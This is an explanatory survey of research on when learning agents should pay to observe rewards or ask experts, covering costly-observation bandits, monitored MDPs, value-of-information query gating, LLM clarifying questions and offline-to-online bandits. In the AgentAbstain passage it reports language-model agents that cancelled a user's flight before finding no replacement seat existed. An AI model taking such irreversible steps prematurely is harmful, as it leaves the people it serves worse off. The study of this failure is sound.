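Exact planning is difficult because the agent can hold so many different beliefs. If two arms each pay 1 or 0, the belief depends on four counts, the successes and failures of each arm. These counts have 176,851 possible combinations after 100 pulls and about 168 million after 1,000. When the agent can also choose whether to observe each reward, *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger and colleagues) puts the number of belief states at order n^(2K) for K arms and n rounds. For six arms and 10,000 rounds, that is 10⁴⁸, ignoring constants. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that in larger decision processes, the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the planning horizon. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) adds that computing each transition requires an average over the whole posterior, so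 exact planning is intractable even with very few ordinary states.

Approximate planners therefore sample models from the current belief. The BAMCP algorithm, from *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012), repeatedly draws a model, simulates a future in it and records the result in a search tree. It converges to the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of simulations goes to infinity.

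### Paying to see rewards

*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a trial of two cheap treatments in which having doctors evaluate each additional patient costs £5,000. After 200 patients, the measured difference between the treatments is tiny. An ordinary bandit algorithm cannot take the £5,000 into account when deciding whether to continue.

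In active reinforcement learning, the agent receives the reward of every action but sees it only if it incurs a cost c. If it tries an unfamiliar action without incurring that cost, it learns nothing about the action's reward. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) studies a related problem in which the agent incurs a cost to see the state.

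Optimism fails here because an optimistic agent never asks. It plans as if its most favorable model were true, and an agent that knows the true model has no reason to ask for information. Posterior sampling fails for the same reason, since it plans as if the sampled model were true. A learner that estimates the value of each action from experience learns not to ask, because asking always yields c less reward than taking the same action without asking.

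The cost of observing rewards also changes how fast regret must grow. A learner needs about 1/Δ² observations to tell apart two arms whose averages differ by Δ. In an ordinary bandit, each pull of the worse arm loses Δ, for a total of about 1/Δ. If each observation costs c, the total is about c/Δ². Picking an arm without finding out which is better could lose nΔ over n rounds. In the hardest case, the loss from finding out equals the loss from not finding out, which gives regret of order √n for the ordinary bandit and c^(1/3) n^(2/3) for the active one. With a million rounds and c = 1, these are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants. *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no algorithm can avoid the higher rate and gives one that achieves it.

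The best plan in a bandit with paid observations is to pay for them for a while and then stop for good. After a round without an observation, the agent knows no more than before and has less time to use anything it learns, so if an observation was not worth its cost in that round, it is not worth it in the next. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) shows that such two-phase plans also do as well as any other when observations of different arms have different costs.

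Deciding when to stop observing is hard because a single observation can seem worthless even when several together are valuable. Suppose one arm is known to average 0.70. A second arm gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the agent considers every average from 0 to 1 equally likely, so its estimate is 0.50. One success would raise the estimate to 0.67, which is still below 0.70, so an agent that considers only the next observation gives it a value of zero and never requests it. But two successes in a row, which have a probability of 1/3, would raise the estimate to 0.75. With 1,000 rounds and c = 2, observing the second arm up to twice, and giving up after a failure, increases expected reward by about 13 after subtracting c for each observation.

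Krueger and colleagues' stopping rule, the mind-changing cost heuristic, estimates how many observations another arm would need to catch up with the current best arm. If an arm has N observations and trails by Δ, the estimate is 2((N + 1)Δ)², rounded up. For N = 9 and Δ = 0.2, this is 8 observations, which cost 16 in total if each costs c = 2. The agent keeps requesting observations only while this total is less than a constant, set by the designer, times the regret it expects from committing to the current best arm now. In simulations of 10,000 rounds with c = 2 and c = 50, the rule never quite beat the best alternative, but its performance was more robust to changes in c.

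With several states, some rewards are not worth observing. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so a reward for being in that position can't affect the choice of moves. Krueger and colleagues tested rules that estimate the value of knowing each reward and set the number of observations in proportion to that value times the number of episodes remaining, divided by c. These rules did best in a task where most states were unavoidable. In a chain with a reward only at the end, they led to too many observations, and choosing a fixed number of observations per action by simulation worked better. When c was high in the chain, never observing rewards did remarkably well, probably because the agent's prior was optimistic and the task was hard.

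Schulze and Evans turned the problem into a Bayes-adaptive one by giving the agent two versions of every action, one that shows the reward but deducts c from it, and one that does neither. They first tried BAMCP on two arms that succeed 20 and 80 percent of the time, with c = 0.5 and up to 40 rounds. Even with 200,000 simulations per decision, it did little better than choosing at random. Seeing the reward is worthwhile only if later actions use the information, but BAMCP estimates much of the future with a simple learner that ignores what the simulation has just revealed. Seeing the reward therefore looks useless in simulation, so the agent doesn't choose to see it in reality either, and the simple learner never gets the data it needs to improve.

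Their version, BAMCP++, lets that learner learn during each simulation. With more than 15 rounds, it earned nearly as much as an agent that always pulls the better arm and pays three times. On 25 random decision processes with five states and three actions, it averaged 60.2, while paying on the first N visits to each state and action averaged 55.7 and a version of the mind-changing rule averaged 48.5. But on a task with ten states and 50 episodes, BAMCP++ scored 32.9 and paying on the first N visits scored 42.9, because the same number of simulations had to cover a much larger tree. Tucker and colleagues note in the *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations Supplementary Material* that BAMCP++ needs far more computation than their own algorithms.

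Questions can also be limited to a fixed number instead of carrying a penalty each. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) start with an offline dataset that contains no rewards and choose B states to label. The learner treats every unlabeled reward as zero or as the lowest possible value. With 100 states and 10 labels, there are about 17 trillion possible selections, but repeatedly adding the state that helps most takes at most 1,000 evaluations and was often close to the best. The most useful labels were on the best policy's path and in states from which the agent could return to near-optimal behavior after a mistake. This search requires measuring how well each trial policy performs, so it suits preparing a selection rule in advance.

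### Rewards the agent may never see

In active reinforcement learning, the agent can see any reward by accepting a penalty. In a monitored Markov decision process, a second process, the monitor, determines which rewards the agent sees. The monitor might be a supervisor who goes home in the evening or a sensor that covers only part of a building. Hidden rewards still count toward the agent's total. The agent may be able to reveal some of them, for example by pressing a button, but others may stay hidden whatever it does.

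*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three paths. One leads to a snake and one to gold. The third leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, but the agent can never see which. An optimistic agent would keep taking the third path because its uncertainty would never shrink. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore aim for the policy that would be best if every permanently hidden reward had its lowest possible value, which in this example means taking the path to the gold.

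The agent doesn't know in advance which rewards are permanently hidden. If it assumed the worst about every reward it had not yet seen, it might never discover those it could see with more effort. The algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, therefore alternates between two kinds of episode:

1. In an "optimize" episode, the agent adds a bonus of order 1/√N to rewards it has seen N times, and assigns the lowest possible value to rewards it has never seen. It also adds bonuses for uncertainty about the transitions and about the monitor's own rewards and costs.
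2. In an "observe" episode, the agent ignores the task and looks for rewards it has never seen. If n attempts at an action have revealed nothing, it gets credit of 1 − e^(−β/n) for trying again, which is an upper confidence bound on the chance of seeing the reward. It also gets a small bonus for rarely tried actions.

With β = 3, the credit is 0.95 after one failed attempt, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred. The agent is thus optimistic about whether it can see a reward, but pessimistic about the reward's value until it sees it.

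With high probability, the policy is within ε of this worst-case optimum on all but about

SAH/(ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ)

steps, up to logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, counting the monitor's, H is the longest episode, and ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If an observable reward appears only 5 percent of the time, the bound is 20 times as high as when it always appears. Kazemipour and colleagues show that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable. The other factors make the guarantee very weak in practice. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, they contribute ten trillion before S, A and H. In the experiments, the researchers used smaller bonuses, tuned by hand for each task.

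One test used a grid with a treasure worth 1, gold worth 0.1, a snake worth −10 and some squares whose reward of −10 was always hidden. A button turned the monitor on, with a penalty of 0.2 per step. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to reach the treasure and avoid the hidden-reward squares, even when the monitor showed rewards only 5 percent of the time. An earlier algorithm, Directed-E², kept visiting those squares because it never corrected its random initial estimates of their rewards. Low initial estimates would also have led it to avoid them eventually, so this part of the advantage comes from pessimism rather than the rest of the new algorithm. Monitored MBIE-EB did better than Directed-E² on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and about equally well on the other five. When it was given the monitor's workings in advance, it needed about 30 percent fewer steps in the 5 percent version of the grid.

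*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a process hopeless if the agent never sees any reward. A pessimistic agent then has no basis for choosing between actions, because it assigns them all the same lowest value.

### Asking when a cautious estimate covers the price

An agent that can query a mentor usually has only a rough estimate of what the answer is worth. Shihab and colleagues, in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, apply pessimism to that estimate. Before each query, their controller predicts the possible replies, works out what the agent would do after each one, and averages the gain compared with not asking. It then subtracts an error margin β and asks only if the result is at least the price of the query. If the estimated gain is 0.05 and the price is 0.02, the agent asks when β is 0.02 but not when β is 0.04.

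If the true gain is always within β of the estimate, the agent never makes a query whose price exceeds its true gain. It may skip a worthwhile query, but only when the estimate is below the price plus β, so the true gain is below the price plus 2β. Its total loss relative to a rule that knows each query's true gain is therefore at most twice the sum of the margins β. That rule considers one query at a time, and the guarantee holds only until the query budget runs out.

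In the main test, a simulated agent had to walk to an object named in an instruction, and a small language model gave advice. These are the results with the smaller of two advisors, averaged over 20 runs of 60 episodes:

| Rule | Return | Queries per run |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.093 | 0 |
| Always ask | 0.056 | 3,408 |
| Ask when uncertain | 0.087 | 557 |
| Ask when the cautious estimate covers the price | 0.122 | 75 |

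Always asking did worst because the agent followed a lot of wrong advice. In another set of runs, raising the penalty for each query from zero to 0.01 reduced the gate's queries from 4.16 to 0.56 per episode, and at 0.05 it made none.

The results do not show that the gate picks the right moments to ask. An agent that made the same number of queries at the start of each episode did about as well as the gated agent. On a second task, the gate did not improve results, though the agent asked about 60 times per run. The theoretical guarantee does not cover the margin that worked, which was about 0.002. The margin that satisfies the theorem was 2.14, which was so large that the agent never asked.

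### Questions from digital assistants

A language-model assistant faces the same choice when a user asks it to book a flight and doesn't mention a budget. Dong and colleagues have the model assign probabilities to what the user might want, simulate the answers to several questions, and ask the question whose value most exceeds the penalty for asking it. If no question's value exceeds its penalty, the assistant acts.

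They tested this on a game that mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. The comparison methods included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model was confident enough. For each cost, the table shows the best of these methods after tuning:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
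| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

Without tuning, the method did better at the three lower costs, but at the highest it did worse than never asking. With accurate probabilities, it would on average do at least as well as never asking, so the assistant must have overestimated what its questions were worth. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

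Users can also correct a wrong answer without being asked. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, the right response is worth 1, a question reduces the reward by 0.2 and a correction reduces it by 0.1. If the assistant has only one attempt, asking is worth 0.8 and acting 0.5. If the user can correct it, acting is worth 0.95, so the assistant should act first. As with the unknown action, asking is less valuable when mistakes can be undone with little loss of reward.

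*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes such corrections in its method, REVOIR. In tests on ambiguous questions with a small language model, allowing corrections led REVOIR to ask fewer questions and reduced its total number of questions and corrections, which was the lowest of any method tested. With a larger model and no corrections, two methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Language models played the users in these tests, so it remains uncertain how much these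 methods would annoy or confuse real people.

REVOIR and the method of Dong and colleagues both look only one question ahead. Like the agent that never observes the second arm, they can reject a question that is worth asking only with a follow-up.

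## Asking experts who are imperfect

An agent that performs nearly as well as its mentor will perform well only if the mentor has good judgment. The mentor was always right in the example where the safe action gives a reward of 0.6 and the unknown action gives 1 or 0. Suppose instead that the mentor is right with probability q, whether the unknown action is good or bad.

### How reliable advice has to be

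Take first the case in which a bad trial ends all reward, and let the agent follow whatever advice it gets. If the unknown action is good, the expert recommends it with probability q and the agent gets T. Otherwise the agent plays safe and gets 0.6T. If the action is bad, the expert warns against it with probability q and the agent gets 0.6T, but a wrong recommendation leaves it with nothing. The average is (0.5q + 0.3)T, so the gain over playing safe, after subtracting the cost c of asking, is

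(0.5q − 0.3)T − c.

Over 1,000 rounds, advice from a perfect expert adds 200 to the agent's expected reward, before subtracting the cost of asking. Advice from an expert who is right 80 percent of the time adds 100. At 60 percent, the advice adds nothing, because an unknown action that the expert recommends is good with probability 0.6, which makes its expected reward equal to the safe action's. Following an expert who guesses at random loses 50 compared with always taking the safe action. The higher the safe action's reward, the more accurate the expert must be for the advice to help. If that reward were 0.9, the expert would have to be right more than 90 percent of the time.

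Second opinions help if the experts' errors are independent. The majority of three experts who are each right 80 percent of the time is right about 90 percent of the time, which raises the value of the advice from 100 to 148. An expert who is asked three times may just repeat the same mistake.

When the agent can undo a bad trial, an expert must be far more reliable to be useful. Suppose an expert who is right 80 percent of the time warns against the unknown action. The action still has a 20 percent chance of being good, and over 1,000 rounds the expected gain from that chance far exceeds the 0.6 that a bad trial loses. The agent should try the action despite the warning, so the expert's answer has no value. A warning should stop the agent only if the expert is right more than 99.85 percent of the time. If the agent obeyed the 80 percent expert anyway, it would average about 760, compared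 with 799.7 for exploring without asking.

These calculations assume that the agent knows q. Suppose, in the irreversible case, that q is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. An agent that treats the expert as right 70 percent of the time gains 50 over 1,000 rounds. An agent that first finds out q can follow the expert if q is 0.9 and ignore it if q is 0.5. Its average gain is 75, so information about the expert is worth 25.

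### Learning whether to trust the expert

*Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) studies a bandit learner that works beside an expert. The learner sees the expert's rewards but not which arm the expert pulled. It starts with a list of possible worlds and a probability for each. If it assumes the expert pulls the best arm, it calculates how likely the expert's rewards would be from the best arm in each world, and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then chooses its own arms by posterior sampling.

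With expert data, the bound on the learner's expected regret over T rounds is

C √(T (H − I)),

where C is a constant that depends on the problem. H, the entropy, measures the learner's initial uncertainty about which arm is best, and I is the average amount by which the expert's data reduces it. With 16 equally likely arms, H is 4 bits. Data that supplies 3 of those bits halves the bound.

Some expert data gives the learner no information about which arm is best. If the learner knows that one arm always pays 1 and the rest pay 0, seeing an expert repeatedly earn 1 doesn't help identify that arm. But suppose there are 50 arms, each of which would pay a different known amount if it were the best and 0 otherwise. Seeing the expert's earnings once then identifies the best arm, which provides 5.6 bits of information, while trying an arm once provides about 0.14 bits on average.

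Jarne Ornia and colleagues also consider a learner that can process only one observation per round, its own or the expert's. Their algorithm estimates how much each would reveal about the best arm and uses the more informative one. They tested it with 500 possible worlds and 50 arms. When the best arm's payouts looked the same in every world, the algorithm correctly ignored the expert. When payouts differed slightly between worlds, its regret after 2,000 rounds was 12 and 8 percent lower than that of learners restricted to one source. When the true best arm had a single unmistakable payout, its regret after 500 rounds was 99 percent lower than without the expert.

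Trusting the expert blindly is dangerous because the learner treats all of the expert's mistakes as evidence about the world. It comes to believe in the world whose best arm would produce payouts most like the ones it saw. If the expert errs only occasionally, this is usually still the true world, and learning takes longer. But an adversary who corrupts enough of the data can make the learner confident in the wrong world, and regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

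The remedy is to treat the expert's habits as another unknown, so the learner keeps joint beliefs about the world and about how often the expert pulls each arm. If the expert's payouts average 0.5, either the best arm pays 0.5 or the expert is choosing badly. A learner that has averaged 0.7 over many pulls of some arm can conclude that the expert is choosing badly. In simulations with an expert who pulled the best arm half the time and a random arm otherwise, a learner that trusted the expert had persistently high regret, while one that modeled the expert learned to rely on its own data. The method assumes that the expert's habits never change and that the payouts are real, and the exact update is usually too hard to compute.

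An agent needs some way to check an imperfect expert's advice. If it is deciding whether to take a possibly fatal action, it cannot safely test that action, so it can judge the expert only by their advice on other matters.

### Five ways to use an imperfect controller

Many factories and vehicles already have a controller that works tolerably well, such as a PID controller, which corrects errors according to their size, their accumulated total and their rate of change. Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, compared five ways for a learner to use such an expert. The learner could consult it in every state at no charge, so the comparison concerns how to use advice, not when to pay for it. All five methods used the same underlying algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), and the same number of tuning trials:

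- IBRL compares the expert's action with the learner's own and takes the one that the critic values more.
- JSRL with a gradual handover lets the expert begin each episode and moves the handover earlier as training goes on.
- JSRL with a warm start lets the expert act for the first part of training and never again.
- Residual SAC adds a limited correction to the expert's action.
- EDGE, the researchers' own method, chooses between the two actions at random, with odds that depend on a pessimistic estimate of each.

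EDGE estimates an action's value by taking the lowest of its critics' values and subtracting κ times the gap between the highest and the lowest. Suppose two critics value the expert's action at 10 and 9 and the learner's at 12 and 6. With κ = 1, the pessimistic estimates are 8 for the expert's action and 0 for the learner's, although the averages are 9.5 and 9. EDGE then uses a second setting, the temperature, to convert the difference between the estimates into a probability. At a temperature of 4, it takes the expert's action 88 percent of the time.

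Each method trained for a million steps, with 100 runs on three of the tasks and 50 on the cheetah. The scores for the learners are averages over the middle half of the runs:

| Method | Aircraft flying a circle | Four water tanks | Glass furnace | Running cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 4,766 | 246 | 4,315 | 291 |
| SAC alone | −6,099 | 243 | 5,406 | 667 |
| IBRL | 9,536 | 239 | 5,413 | 814 |
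| JSRL, gradual handover | 9,291 | 239 | 5,405 | 818 |
| JSRL, warm start | 9,651 | 237 | 5,409 | 774 |
| Residual SAC | 3,211 | 250 | 5,424 | 739 |
| EDGE | 9,409 | 243 | 5,416 | 751 |

The expert made an enormous difference on the aircraft task, where the aircraft can crash, and a moderate one on the cheetah task. On the tanks and the furnace, every method finished within about 3 percent of SAC alone. Berthelot and colleagues write that no method beat the expert on those two tasks, but in their figures every learner beat the furnace's expert controller by about a quarter.

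They identify three ways to fail, one of which is that IBRL can develop a blind spot. Wherever the critic rates the expert's action higher, the learner takes it and gets no new data about its own action, much as LCB never retries a neglected arm. On the tanks, this left IBRL less than 2 percent below SAC alone, and the effect did not appear on the furnace. In a shorter test on the aircraft, a version with IBRL's selection rule scored 2,293. Adding EDGE's penalty for disagreement raised the score to 5,468, replacing the selection rule with random choice raised it to 6,109, and making both changes raised it to 6,230.

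Residual SAC limits how far the learner can correct the expert's actions, so it fails when the expert is too poor for the permitted correction to repair them. On the aircraft, it did worse than the expert alone. The limit helps when the expert is nearly as good as any policy the learner could find, because the learner then performs well from the first step.

JSRL with a warm start depends on the quality of its early data. It had the best score on the aircraft with a well-tuned expert, but its score fell to −6,590 with a badly tuned one. EDGE scored −4,745 in the same test, which is better but still a failure. Further tests after training shifted the expert's actions by a constant amount and added noise to the observations. On the aircraft, only Residual SAC still had a positive score under these disturbances.

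From these results they derive a rule for choosing a method:

| Situation | Recommended | To avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Expert scores at least 90 percent of what SAC reaches alone, and failure does not end the episode | Residual SAC | IBRL |
| Expert scores at most 60 percent, and failure does not end the episode | IBRL, JSRL with gradual handover | Residual SAC |
| Failure ends the episode | JSRL with gradual handover, EDGE | Residual SAC |
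| Expert may be badly tuned during training | JSRL with gradual handover, EDGE | JSRL with warm start |
| Actions or observations will be disturbed in use | Residual SAC | |

The rule comes from the same four tasks it summarizes, so it still needs to be tested on new ones. Using it also requires an estimate of how well SAC would do alone, which the researchers suggest getting from a pilot run about a tenth of the usual length.

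### Whether agents notice that they need help

An agent that has to ration its questions must first notice that it needs help. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to call a person when they were stuck, for instance after knocking an object off a table. A classifier estimated the probability that the robot could still recover, and the robot called for a reset when this fell below one half. People labeled past states to train the classifier. Because a stuck robot stays stuck, a binary search can find when it got stuck, using about 17 labels for a run of 100,000 states. On two object-handling tasks, the robots needed about 100 resets in three million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods.

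The robots also learned to avoid such states, but they called for help only after entering one. This works when a person can put the object back on the table, but not with traps, where the agent must ask before it acts.

Trinh and colleagues found a similar delay in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the test levels the coin was somewhere else, and the agent ran past it. The researchers let the agent ask a better-trained agent for an action whenever it was uncertain what to do. This improved its score, but the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better, probably because some of the questions came before the agent had missed the coin.

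To see what a good rule would look like, they trained two rules for when to ask on the test levels, which a real agent could not do. One took the screen as input, and it asked on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other took only the agent's internal features as input, and it asked less often when the coin was visible than when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins were often found. The agent's features apparently contained no information about the coin.

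In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods of deciding when to hand control to an expert, in 19 environments that included games, mazes and a robot arm. The agent never met the expert during training, and each step under the expert's control reduced its score. No method came first in more than three environments, and in several, asking at random with a well-chosen frequency beat more sophisticated rules. Rules trained with access to the test conditions did much better in 10 of the 19 environments, so the other methods had a lot of room for improvement. The rules trained this way usually worked best when given the raw observations, which suggests that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't develop internal signals that show when it needs help.

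Language-model agents have the same weakness, although they can ask in plain words. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. A database question might ask for "quick pit stops" without defining quick. The agent could put questions to a simulated colleague, who answered only those about a missing fact. Because the gaps usually came to light during the work, the agent could not simply ask everything at the start. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within three attempts, and the percentage of gaps the agent asked about:

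| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, must ask | Gaps asked about | Programming tasks, all facts given | Programming tasks, must ask | Gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 |

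The fall is steep partly because an agent needs every missing fact to complete a task. An agent with an independent 60 percent chance of noticing each of four gaps notices all four only 13 percent of the time. The models, which date from early 2026, also failed in different ways. The two GPT models rarely asked and built on wrong assumptions, while Gemini asked broader questions on the database tasks, and only 36 percent of those concerned a real gap. Reinforcement learning that rewarded relevant questions and penalized needless ones improved a smaller model's questions and success rate, and the gains carried over between programming and database tasks.

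Recognizing a problem late does the most harm when an action is irreversible. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but a single change in the other means that it should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right, and guessing gets at most a quarter right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of the pairs right, and 13 of the 17 models got fewer than half. Some agents noticed the problem only after acting. When told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they canceled before finding that no suitable seat existed, then reported this to a user who now had no flight. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at stopping when they should.

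An outside procedure can instead choose which decisions the expert studies. *SynAct* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) has an agent attempt a task eight times and looks for situations in which different actions led to different final results. A decision scores one bit if four runs take one action and end one way while the other four take another action and end another way, and zero if the result is the same whichever action the agent takes. The expert, a stronger language model in their tests, studies the highest-scoring decisions and writes a short rule for the agent to use later. Accuracy rose in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 11.7 percentage points on average after the best number of rounds. Much of this gain may come from the expert's rules rather than the choice of decisions, since choosing decisions at random gave indistinguishable gains after one round under the final test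 procedure.

The score also depends on the agent's attempts differing from one another. If the agent makes the same confident mistake in all eight attempts, as the CoinRun agent would by running past the coin every time, the score is zero and the expert never sees the decision.

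## Changing from pessimism to optimism as online time grows

An agent with no expert to ask may still have a record of earlier decisions. For example, a company that replaces its ad-selection program has the old program's log, and the new program can keep learning once it is in use. Learning from such a record and then from new experience is called offline-to-online learning. In the simplest version, the learner starts with m recorded pulls of a bandit's arms and then plays T rounds of its own. When T = 1, this is the offline problem, where LCB is the usual choice, but when T is very large, the learner has time to explore and UCB does better. Sentenac and colleagues study what the learner should do between these extremes, including when T is unknown.

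### Why one yardstick is not enough

If regret against the best arm were the only measure, UCB would be the right choice for every T. Sentenac and colleagues prove that when UCB uses the logged data, its worst-case regret is of the best possible order at every horizon, up to logarithmic factors. LCB matches UCB at T = 1, as Xiao and colleagues found, but does worse at larger T.

But UCB can initially do much worse than the policy it replaces. Suppose the log holds 9,900 pulls of a common arm, with an average reward of 0.60, and 100 pulls of a rare arm, with an average of 0.55. If UCB adds 1/√n to each average, where n is the arm's number of pulls, the upper bounds are 0.61 and 0.65, so it picks the rare arm. If the averages are right, its expected reward on that pull is 0.55, compared with 0.5995 for the behavior policy, which pulled the common arm 99 percent of the time.

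LCB picks the common arm, which is a mistake if the rare arm is really worth 0.70. It then loses 0.10 compared with the best arm, as much as UCB could lose in a similarly bad case. But it loses only 0.001 compared with the behavior policy, because that policy rarely pulled the rare arm either. So only regret against the behavior policy separates the two rules here. Regret against the best arm is still needed, because a learner that repeated the behavior policy forever would have no regret against that policy and would never improve.

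### How the rates change

The worst-case rates below ignore constants and logarithms. K is the number of arms, m_i is the number of records of arm i, and m_min is the number of records of the least-sampled arm. The rates against the behavior policy are upper bounds.

| Rounds | UCB, best arm | LCB, best arm | UCB, behavior policy | LCB, behavior policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 1/√m_min | 1/√m_min | 1/√m_min | Σ√m_i / m |
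| T = m | √(Km) | m/√m_min | √(Km) | Σ√m_i |
| T much larger than m | √(KT) | T/√m_min | √(KT) | TΣ√m_i / m |

The quantity Σ√m_i/m is the average width of the arms' intervals, weighted by how often the behavior policy pulled each arm. It appears because LCB picks the arm with the highest lower end. That lower end is at least as high as the weighted average of all the lower ends, which is below the behavior policy's value by at most twice the average width. A rarely pulled arm may have a very wide interval, but it adds little to the average.

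For the log with 9,900 and 100 records, the rates are:

| Rounds | UCB, best arm | LCB, best arm | UCB, behavior policy | LCB, behavior policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 1,000 | 141 | 110 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,400 | 100,000 | 1,400 | 11,000 |

At one round, LCB's bound against the behavior policy is about a ninth of UCB's. By 10,000 rounds, which is the length of the log, the two bounds are close. At a million rounds, UCB has the lower bound on both measures, because LCB never explores and can keep losing up to 0.1 per round against the best arm. Sentenac and colleagues find that when the log covers all arms equally, UCB is at least as good as LCB on both measures at every horizon.

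### OTO's exploration budget

Their algorithm, OTO (offline-to-online), switches between the two rules. It explores only while it can afford to, given a benchmark that it should be able to match by playing safe:

1. Compute β, which is twice the average width in the log, weighted by the number of records of each arm.
2. Find the highest lower end in the log, and subtract αβ from it. The result is the benchmark γ, and α is a setting that the designer chooses.
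3. In each round, find the arm U that UCB would pull and the arm L that LCB would pull.
4. Compute the exploration budget. Pull U if the budget is positive and L otherwise.

The budget is the sum of three parts:

- for every earlier round in which OTO followed UCB, the current lower end of the arm it pulled, minus γ;
- the lower end of U, minus γ;
- αβ times the number of rounds in which OTO has followed LCB so far, plus αβ times the number of rounds left after this one.

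For each arm, OTO keeps the highest lower confidence bound it has calculated, so these bounds never fall. If the confidence intervals hold, each round of LCB therefore beats the benchmark by at least αβ in expectation. The last part of the budget includes this surplus for future rounds as well as past ones, which lets OTO explore at the start, when it has the most time to use what it learns.

In the example, β is about 0.022. With α = 1, γ is about 0.568, which is 0.118 above the rare arm's lower end of 0.45. With only one round, the budget is −0.118 and OTO plays LCB. With ten rounds, the nine remaining rounds add 0.197, so the budget is positive and OTO tries the rare arm once. If that pull returns 0.55, the budget falls to −0.06, and OTO plays the common arm from then on. With 1,000 rounds, the budget starts at almost 22. If the rare arm keeps returning 0.55, OTO can pull it about 180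 times, enough to bring its upper end below the common arm's.

With α = 0 the budget is never positive, so OTO is the same as LCB. A large α makes OTO behave like UCB. Sentenac and colleagues got their best results with α between 0.1 and 1.

If T is unknown, OTO starts with an estimate of two rounds and doubles the estimate whenever the number of rounds played exceeds it. Each doubling adds to the budget and can start another short period of exploration.

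### What OTO guarantees

With probability at least 1 − 2Tδ, where δ sets the confidence level of the intervals, OTO's regret against the behavior policy over a known horizon T is at most

(1 + α)βT.

For an unknown horizon, 1 + 2α replaces 1 + α. Here β includes the logarithmic factor √(2 ln(K/δ)) that the intervals need in order to hold in every round. Regret against the best arm is at most

Σ Δ_i × max(0, 4 ln(K/δ)/Δ_i² − m_i) + 12K ln(K/δ)/(αβ) + K,

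where Δ_i is arm i's gap to the best arm. The first term has the same form as UCB's own bound, and the second is the price of the budget. A larger α lowers that price but weakens the guarantee against the behavior policy.

The constants are large. For the two-arm log with a million rounds and δ = 1/T², β is about 0.082. With α = 1, the budget adds about 8,200 to the bound against the best arm, and OTO may lose up to 0.16 per round against the behavior policy. With α = 0.1, the budget adds about 82,000, and the loss per round may be up to 0.09.

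OTO did well in simulations. Sentenac and colleagues used 20 arms, with 200 records of each of the first ten and none of the others. In one bandit, the recorded arms had an average reward of 0.5 and the rest 0.25. LCB beat UCB over both 200 and 2,000 rounds, and OTO explored at first, ran out of budget and switched to LCB. In a second bandit, one unrecorded arm had an average reward of 0.75. LCB still did better over 200 rounds, which were too few for UCB to benefit from its exploration, and OTO again switched to LCB. Over 2,000 rounds UCB did far better, and OTO played like UCB throughout. OTO lost some reward in this longer run when it did not know the horizon, because it guessed too short a horizon, and returned to LCB each time this left it without a budget.

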